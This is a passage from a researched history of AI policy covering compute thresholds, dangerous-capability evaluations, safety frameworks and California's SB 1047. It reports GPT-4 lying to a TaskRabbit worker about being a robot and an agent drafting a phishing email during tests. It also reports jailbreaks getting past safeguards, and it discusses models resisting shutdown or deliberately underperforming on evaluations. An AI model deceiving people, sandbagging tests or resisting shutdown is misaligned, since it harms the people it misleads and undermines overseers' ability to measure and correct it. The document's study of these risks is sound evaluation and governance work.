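The order also gave no reason for setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold made sense in principle. Models for biology and chemistry are usually much smaller than language models, and when researchers set one drug-discovery tool to look for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands in under six hours. But GPT-3, a general language model, had already passed 10²³ operations, and the order did not explain how much biological data made a model count as "primarily" biological.

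### What the executive order required

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order is formally titled, was mainly concerned with giving the government information. Companies above the line had to report:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
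- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. It also required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training very large models.

Developers did not need permission to train or release a model. The section called for test results but did not require any particular test. At the time, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the first reports would cover plans.

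The threshold was easy to misread. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), described the order as covering models trained on 10²⁶ operations "per second". The order's threshold for models is a total number of operations, while its threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, is a speed. A cluster exactly at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

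As Matheny had suggested, Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Neil Chilson (2024) objected in testimony to a House committee that the order imposed new regulation on AI developers without authorization from Congress. Better measurements would not have answered this objection, because it was about who may make such a rule.

### Where 10²⁵ came from

European negotiators were finishing the AI Act when Biden signed his order, and their drafts closely resembled it. On November 28, 2023, the Spanish government, then chair of the Council of the European Union, circulated a compromise that presumed a model to have "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft defined a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as the order. As a separate measure of reach, it would have counted a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU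 as having a significant effect on the market.

Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a version dated December 6, lowered the threshold tenfold to 10²⁵. It also changed the measure from the compute used for training to the "cumulative" amount, and dropped the automatic test based on business users. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators had provisionally agreed to this approach. Officials could still consider the number of business users as one criterion when judging a model individually.

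The compromise gives no reason for the reduction. According to a press account, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the aim was to capture the frontier models of the time. It also said that negotiators had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to fully reconcile, since setting a threshold to capture current models requires an estimate of their compute, though advisers may have made one before the final talks. The Commission's explanation is consistent with GPT-4's compute, which lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, above the December threshold but below the November one.

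Experts disagreed about whether the new threshold was too high or too low. Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote on December 9 that it was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

Clark reached this view by estimating the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed H100 chips running at 40% of full speed and rented at $2 an hour. At the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run would need about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, which he raised by half to $104 million to allow for bugs and failed attempts. The same method gave about $10 million for the European threshold. Few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million,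 and he guessed that the French company Mistral was among those over the European threshold. He and Hacker could both be right, because Hacker had counted the models that existed in December 2023, while Clark considered which companies could afford to build the next ones. Training runs also cost less as chips improve, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time.

### What the European threshold triggers

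Under the final Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

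The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The American order had no similar provision for models below its interim threshold, although the Commerce Department could have created one by changing the technical conditions.

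The word "cumulative" makes the two thresholds less comparable than they look. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts compute used for work such as fine-tuning the model or generating artificial training data for it, if the purpose is to improve the model before release. A developer therefore cannot simply compare its 6ND estimate with 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission that shares its title with an earlier paper, warns that the term still needs clarifying. One of its four authors is Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who had helped record the compute used in earlier training runs.

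### Which caveats survived

Technical and governance researchers communicated well about the basic finding. Within four years of the scaling-laws paper, two governments had adopted the same measure in nearly the same words. Both also followed the advice to keep the threshold open to revision. The order required the Commerce Department to define the conditions and revise them "as needed on a regular basis", and the 10²⁶ threshold applied only until the department had defined them. The Act lets the Commission change its threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

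Europe's rules stayed closer than the US order to the advice to treat compute only as a filter. In Europe, the threshold leads to evaluations, and officials can correct it in individual cases. The US threshold led to reports that could have informed later decisions, but the order did not say what the government would do if a report was alarming.

Neither text set a timetable for reviewing its threshold. A survey of American federal agencies found that they were more likely to review their rules when they were given a fixed interval. The omission mattered because the compute needed to reach a given capability was already falling. Researchers estimated that improvements in language model algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European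 threshold. Improvements made after pretraining could have the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more training compute.

Updating the thresholds also requires knowing their purpose. The American order targeted dangerous capabilities, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. For that purpose, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The EU defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so its threshold should follow the leading developers and rise if they keep using more compute. The 2025 study recommends the second approach, with the threshold used to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but still lists "which models should be captured" among the points that need clarifying. Scientists can estimate how many models a threshold will cover but cannot say how many it should cover,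 and the negotiators left no clear answer.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before anyone had to update the American rule. California's legislators had already used the order's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53 after the revocation.

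## 2022 to 2024: How dangerous-capability tests entered policy

A compute threshold lets a government pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but the government still needs a way to examine them. Biden's order asked companies for the results of their red-team tests without naming a test they had to run. By then, a small group of technical researchers had been developing dangerous-capability evaluations for about a year. These tests check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. By the end of 2024, the method had spread from one nonprofit to the leading companies and two governments, but the company that made a model still decided whether to release it.

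### How an evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the large developers' safety plans. Evaluators begin with a threat, which is a way someone could use the model to do serious harm or the model could do harm by itself. They cannot safely test the harm directly, so they design proxy tasks, smaller tasks that a dangerous model ought to be able to do. If the threat is an attack on a company's network, a proxy task might be to find a flaw in a practice server and use it to read a hidden file.

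The evaluators then try to get the model to succeed, which researchers call elicitation. A language model only produces text, so evaluators often connect it to a program that lets it act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command. The program carries out the action on a virtual computer and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses its next action. Evaluators may also reword the prompt, repair tools that don't work, and let the model try again.

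A model that solves a task on one try in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries "pass@10". It is a sensible measure when an attacker could easily see that an attempt had failed and start over.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so evaluators may compare the model with human experts, an earlier model, or people who have only a search engine. Someone then has to judge how much risk the comparison implies. If the model does well on the proxy tasks, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, delay the release or stop training. If it does badly, the developer usually assumes that it lacks the dangerous ability.

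Developers also want warning about models they have not yet trained, so evaluators look for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for someone to run a test before the dangerous ability arrives.

### A biological example

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one of the most detailed published evaluations, tested whether GPT-4 might make it easier to find information about creating a known biological weapon. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a weapon. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so participants could not combine their answers into a single plan.

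OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, because refusals would have hidden what information the model could provide. Graders scored the participants' answers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

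Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. The researchers found no evidence that the model saved time. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

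That conclusion depended partly on the researchers' statistical method. They made many comparisons, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so they applied a stricter standard to each. They acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else. Standard methods are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but the researchers pointed out that missing a danger could be far worse in this case. With about 25 people in each arm of the study, they could detect only very large effects.

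The researchers also had to decide what would count as dangerous, and they used a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the difference was not significant. The researchers did not know how much extra access to information would create a serious risk. They also did not test whether anyone could turn the information into a weapon, which takes laboratory skill and equipment. The result could not have stopped GPT-4's release, because the model had already been public for ten months.

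### The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, to test whether the model could survive and spread without human help. Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team that ran these tests, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that she wanted someone to check whether potentially dangerous systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before they had access to the internet.

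OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether the model, with a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions ARC tested were ineffective at this.

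In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This shows that GPT-4 could tell a useful lie, but it is weaker evidence that it could act independently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's full account describes heavy human help.

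The team later became independent as METR, and Kinniment and colleagues published fuller results. They built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest. In one of the hardest tasks, an agent had to get a student's university password by sending a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the messages. The agent planned the attack and wrote a plausible email, but it had researched a different person with the student's name.

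Staff overrode ten refusals during that run, about 6% of the agent's actions, because they wanted to measure what the model could do regardless of its willingness. They judged that the agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. Models have since far surpassed these results, as OpenAI's agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

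ARC brought the idea into OpenAI by running the tests itself, but it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the final version. When OpenAI released the model, it warned that no one could reliably judge the model's risky abilities until ARC had fine-tuned it and tested the final version. A frightening result might have persuaded OpenAI to wait, but ARC had no power over the release. METR held that when a system brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it".

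### A plan for using the results

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed a way to connect such tests to decisions. Its 21 authors came from both groups. They included Christiano, Jack Clark, Jess Whittlestone, OpenAI's Jade Leung, and Allan Dafoe, who in 2018 had asked technical researchers for ways to verify safety and now worked at Google DeepMind. Leung had helped organize a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations that February, and discussions there contributed to the paper.

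The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that evaluators test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it was inclined to do so. The paper predicted that inclination would be harder to test. For example, a model may calmly accept being shut down in a conversation but act differently when it has a real chance to prevent it.

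Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were wrong. Under this rule, governments and companies could start testing capabilities while alignment researchers were still working out how to test a model's goals. The rule probably helps explain why capability tests entered policy so much faster than alignment tests.

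Under the proposal, worrying results could delay a training run or prevent a release, and risky training might eventually need regulators' approval in advance. Shevlane and colleagues asked governments to require outside audits and to make clear in regulation that companies should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. Governments did not adopt that part of the plan at first, and companies began to make promises instead.

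### Companies write their own rules

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. In it, the company credited ARC's evaluation team with originating the general approach and helping to design the tests for autonomy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

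Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It also promised not to release a third-level model without stronger safeguards, and to pause training if its safety work could not keep up. Under the policy, a model that succeeded at half of a listed set of autonomy tasks would count as showing early signs of self-replication.

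OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Such documents are now called frontier safety frameworks. Under them, a test result could stop a release only because the company had promised to act on it. The company also chose the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy.

Over the same period, the companies began routinely running tests that had started with an outside group. In 2024 OpenAI ran autonomous-replication tests on its model GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model succeeded in none of 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. OpenAI also used some of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks, and the model failed all ten attempts.

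### Bletchley and the first institutes

In 2023 the British government brought the method into public administration by setting up a taskforce on frontier AI, which recruited technical researchers and worked with ARC's evaluation team. That November the government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. The declaration singled out the most advanced models and listed misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the risks.

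At the summit, Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The United States announced its own institute (US AISI, also renamed in 2025) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leung left OpenAI to become the British institute's chief technology officer, and in April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one. Both had helped write the 2023 plan for using evaluations, and they now led technical work at the institutes carrying it out.

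The institutes depended on the companies' cooperation because no law required developers to let governments test models before release. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to allow this for their next models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet given UK AISI access. UK AISI published its first technical results the following month, covering the safeguards and the cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities of models that were already public. US AISI signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

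### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a second summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies made broader promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and explain how the company would check whether a model was near a threshold. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

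Within eight months, the commitments turned policies like Anthropic's into an international expectation. Government negotiators brought the idea into the commitments, working from three companies' drafts. On paper, a test result could now stop a release at any of the 16 companies. But each company set its own thresholds, though the commitments called for it to consider outside views, including its home government's where appropriate. The commitments also included no penalty for a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own framework.

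Publication was the easiest promise to check, but a published framework does not show that a company would really cancel a profitable model.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on October 22. They published a report in November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described this as the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests.

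The British cyber evaluation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) consisted of 47 challenges. In each one, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a computer system. Specialists had written 32 of them privately, partly so that the model would not have seen the answers in training. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Most were at level 1 (a technical person with no security background) or level 2 (an apprentice with one to three years in the profession).

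| Model | 29 tasks at level 1, solved within ten tries | 14 tasks at level 2, solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 36% |
| Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 0% |

The new model solved only one more level 2 task than its predecessor, five of 14 (36%) compared with four (29%). The institutes reported their margins of error and warned readers not to treat the comparison as a reliable ranking. No model solved any of the three tasks rated level 3 or above.

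The British institute also had experts help the model with some challenges it had failed. On one challenge, an expert gave the model the right strategy and part of the code, but it still couldn't write a working attack. Testing this way is useful because a real attacker may know enough to help the model past an obstacle.

The results on safeguards were worse. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most worked. British testers could also routinely get past the safeguards. When the American testers gave the model biology software, it did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, an analysis by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said these findings showed "significant shortcomings" and cited them as evidence that the institutes are important.

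The findings did not stop the release, which US AISI and UK AISI had no authority to block. The institutes wrote in a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as indicating whether the model was safe or suitable for release. Their shorter public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, called the findings preliminary. In December they published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyber and AI development.

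### What a test can prove

Evaluators know a model can break into a practice server if it does so in a test, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. When researchers on another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An official relying on the first figure would have badly underestimated the model.

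OpenAI saw no successes in 100 trials of autonomous replication with GPT-4o. If the true success rate had been 3% and the trials were independent, the chance of that result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result suggests a rate below roughly 3%. But that limit applies only to the agent OpenAI built and the tasks it chose, and more trials would not change this. A different agent built on the same model could do much better. METR (2024) ran experiments to estimate how much modest extra effort could improve performance, since the developer or someone who had stolen the model might make such improvements.

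Barnett and Thiergart think the difficulty is more manageable when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators then need to draw out the model's abilities better than likely attackers can, which may be possible if evaluators can fine-tune the model and attackers can't. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. When the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find almost everything it can do, even if it recognizes the test and deliberately performs badly. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to do that.

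Apollo Research, a British group that evaluates AI models, called for a "science of evals" in January 2024. Its director, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that the field lacked established methods for deciding how much to trust a result. For example, small changes in a prompt could change a score, and different evaluators could measure the same ability in different ways. AI evaluators were still developing the kind of agreed tests and safety margins that engineers in older industries have.

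Even with perfect measurements, a government could not have known when to act until somebody decided how much risk to accept. The same was true of the compute thresholds, and no law gave either institute the job of deciding. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold for autonomy, at 50%, but this was unusual. OpenAI's researchers had admitted that they could not say what increase in biological knowledge would be dangerous, and the joint tests had no pass mark.

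Governments lacked a way to establish that a model was safe, and they had not given anyone the power to block one that might not be. These gaps mattered more than poor communication, because the governments had been warned about the limits of testing. Kinniment and colleagues stated the limits of their tests in their abstract, and the institutes stated theirs near the beginning of their report. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that models might have undiscovered abilities and that people might trust evaluations too much.

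In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart proposed a rule to deal with the missing science. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and stop development if the justification was inadequate. This would make the uncertainty visible. But Barnett and Thiergart believed that nobody could currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a strict regulator might have to halt work on frontier models. A government could understand the argument and still reject it because of the cost of halting that work.

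Defenders of testing replied that governments could not wait for a finished science of evaluation, because they had to develop it by running tests. Shevlane and colleagues had called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. The two institutes argued that each independent assessment would make later ones more precise and reliable. They had some evidence from the Claude tests, in which the model performed better after British staff repaired faulty tools.

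The institutes also had to learn to work together. In October and November 2024, staff from the British, American and Singaporean institutes met weekly while testing Meta's Llama 3.1. According to NIST, they knew some of their benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models, but used them anyway because the purpose was to practice joint testing.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from later work on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (CAISI is the American institute's new name) reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's system for blocking jailbreaks, and that its engineers used the findings to improve the system. The main objection to capability tests matters less here because a tester who gets past a safeguard has proved that it has a weakness, and engineers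 can fix that weakness without knowing whether others remain.

This is a company's account of its own work, and it does not show that voluntary testing was the only way to build these skills. A law could have funded the same experts and guaranteed them access. But the expertise lasted. In September 2026, METR was still evaluating models before their release and published a summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5. It had recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

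Companies also began to treat inconclusive test results more cautiously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies themselves decided which safeguards were enough for release.

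## 2024: The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators tried to take some of that decision away from the companies. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The bill would have legally required large developers to run the safety tests they had promised, and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. AI researchers campaigned on both sides, and several of Newsom's reasons for the veto were technical.

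### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The 10²⁶ figure came from Biden's order. A state agency was to revise the compute figures every year, starting by January 2027, but could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

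*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, the bill's $100 million cost condition would have set the real threshold, at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The paper also cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would have raised that threshold over time. The agency could have lowered the compute figure as algorithms improved, but a model that cost $60 million to train would still have been exempt.

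Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
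- losses on the same scale from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Under the bill, the developer had to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

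The developer still made the first judgment about release, but the attorney general could challenge it in court. A first violation of the safety duties carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and later violations up to 30%. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order.

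### How the bill changed

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler (2024) describes how legislators dropped a state division that would have overseen developers and received their safety certifications. They also removed criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, while the original draft had asked for "reasonable assurance".

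Some objections to the early drafts concerned what was technically possible. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. No evaluator could have supported such a guarantee, since a test that doesn't find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A standard of reasonable care is easier to meet because it depends on what a careful developer would do.

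Anthropic had suggested amendments to SB 1047, and after legislators adopted some of them, the company gave the bill what Kohler calls "measured support". Some advocates of regulation complained that the compromise was too weak.

### Shutting down a model that anyone can download

The best-known technical objection concerned the shutdown rule. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own computers, and the company cannot switch those copies off. In an August essay for Fortune, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that under the rule, programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker could disable. She expected students and academic researchers to suffer most, because they depend on open models.

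Wiener had already answered this point on July 1. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) told the two prominent startup investors that he had amended the bill to clarify that the rule stopped applying once a model left its developer's possession. The final text confirms this by defining a full shutdown as halting training and halting the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction in an open reply to Li, *Dear Fei-Fei*.

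The error spread anyway. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, repeated it in a letter to Wiener the day after Li's essay appeared (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener corrected her four days later. According to notes on journalist Garrison Lovely's article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, a letter from members of Congress and a statement by former House speaker Nancy Pelosi both cited Li prominently. Communication failed even though the bill's text was public.

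Other parts of the bill did create a difficulty for open models. They required a developer to test how later modifications might make its model dangerous and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified copies. Someone who downloads a model can often train its safeguards away. If the model could help with a biological weapon without those safeguards, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to prevent such releases, because nobody can recall published weights. Lofgren preferred the advice of a federal agency, which had concluded in July that the government should monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

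### Tests without standards

Lofgren's stronger objection was that the bill relied on science that did not exist. She wrote that developers had no standardized evaluations that could confidently establish that a model could cause critical harm, yet their liability would depend on such tests. In a later letter, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

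Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that companies had already promised at Seoul to run safety tests and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published draft guidance. He argued that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

The final text partly supports him. It required developers to "consider" industry practice and official guidance, but not to follow a particular test. A court could have judged whether a developer took reasonable care by comparing the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Courts often apply such standards to new technologies. But only a few companies would have trained models this expensive, and if they all tested badly, the comparison would have excused them all.

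SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in January 2026, but it gave the state until January 2027 to issue binding requirements for them. For up to a year, auditors might have had to certify compliance using only "best practices", and the field had hardly any.

### Researchers on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, of Meta, opposed it. Fortune (2024) named him among the critics in July, along with Li and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. Another 228 people, headed by the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

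The best argument against the bill was that it regulated the development of models instead of harmful uses of AI. Kohler reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted the law to focus on uses. A general-purpose model can help a student with chemistry homework or help a poisoner, and its developer can't foresee every use. Li argued that holding the original developer liable for someone else's misuse would make programmers cautious about everything they built. She also thought the bill ignored present harms such as bias and deepfakes, though Wiener pointed out that other bills before the legislature dealt with many of these.

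Supporters worried about harms that no lawsuit could repair. Punishing the person who released an engineered virus would not stop a pandemic, they argued, so someone had to check a model for such dangers before its release. Anthropic thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and considered it light because it let developers design their own protocols and tests.

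Experts on both sides knew that models could be misused, but they disagreed about how soon a model might make a catastrophe much easier and whether anyone could usefully judge that before deployment. Neither side could prove its answer in 2024. Some of the experts also had money at stake. Li had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investors fighting the bill, and LeCun worked for a company that would have had to comply. These interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but Anthropic came out in favor of the bill even though it would also have been regulated.

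### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

In July 2024, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk was too unstable to support a fixed threshold. She had co-written the 2023 paper that gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a compute threshold.

Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models were improving fast. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon, which had 180 billion. She attributed such gains to cleaner data and better training methods, and thought a new kind of network could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

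She also pointed to improvements that add little or nothing to training compute. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, give it a search engine, or have it write many answers and keep the best one. Hooker cited an estimate that such methods could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

Her third argument was that nobody had said exactly what to count. Some models send each question to only a few of their many parts, and it was unclear whether the compute for the unused parts counted. It was also unclear how to count a product that combined several models, each below the threshold. SB 1047 gave no method for counting operations, so it left these questions open.

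Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically. Regulators would score models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that worried them, and examine the top-scoring 5 to 10% each year.

Her evidence about small models is weaker than it looks. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so by the 6ND formula, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 80 billion if it trains on ten times as much text. Her examples also show new small models outperforming old large ones rather than the best models of the day. Her point about improvements after training is much harder to answer, because it applies to the leading developers as well.

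### The threshold as a filter

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler agreed that compute was a very crude measure of risk, because it is only loosely tied to a model's abilities, which are only loosely tied to risk. But they thought Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold, which was only to select models for closer testing. They found no other measure that was easy to calculate, hard to manipulate and available before training.

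In October 2024 the AI newsletter Transformer published a similar defense, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, with more attention to cost. If regulators dropped the threshold and judged every model by its abilities, every developer would have to pay for dangerous-capability evaluations, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Regulators would also collect thousands of test results for models that were very unlikely to be dangerous.

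SB 1047 mostly fitted this description, since it required developers to test large models and barred release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk. But Heim and Koessler had also advised that a crude measure should trigger light duties, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary. SB 1047 required yearly audits and a shutdown capability for every covered model. Unlike the EU's law, it did not exempt developers who showed that their model was harmless.

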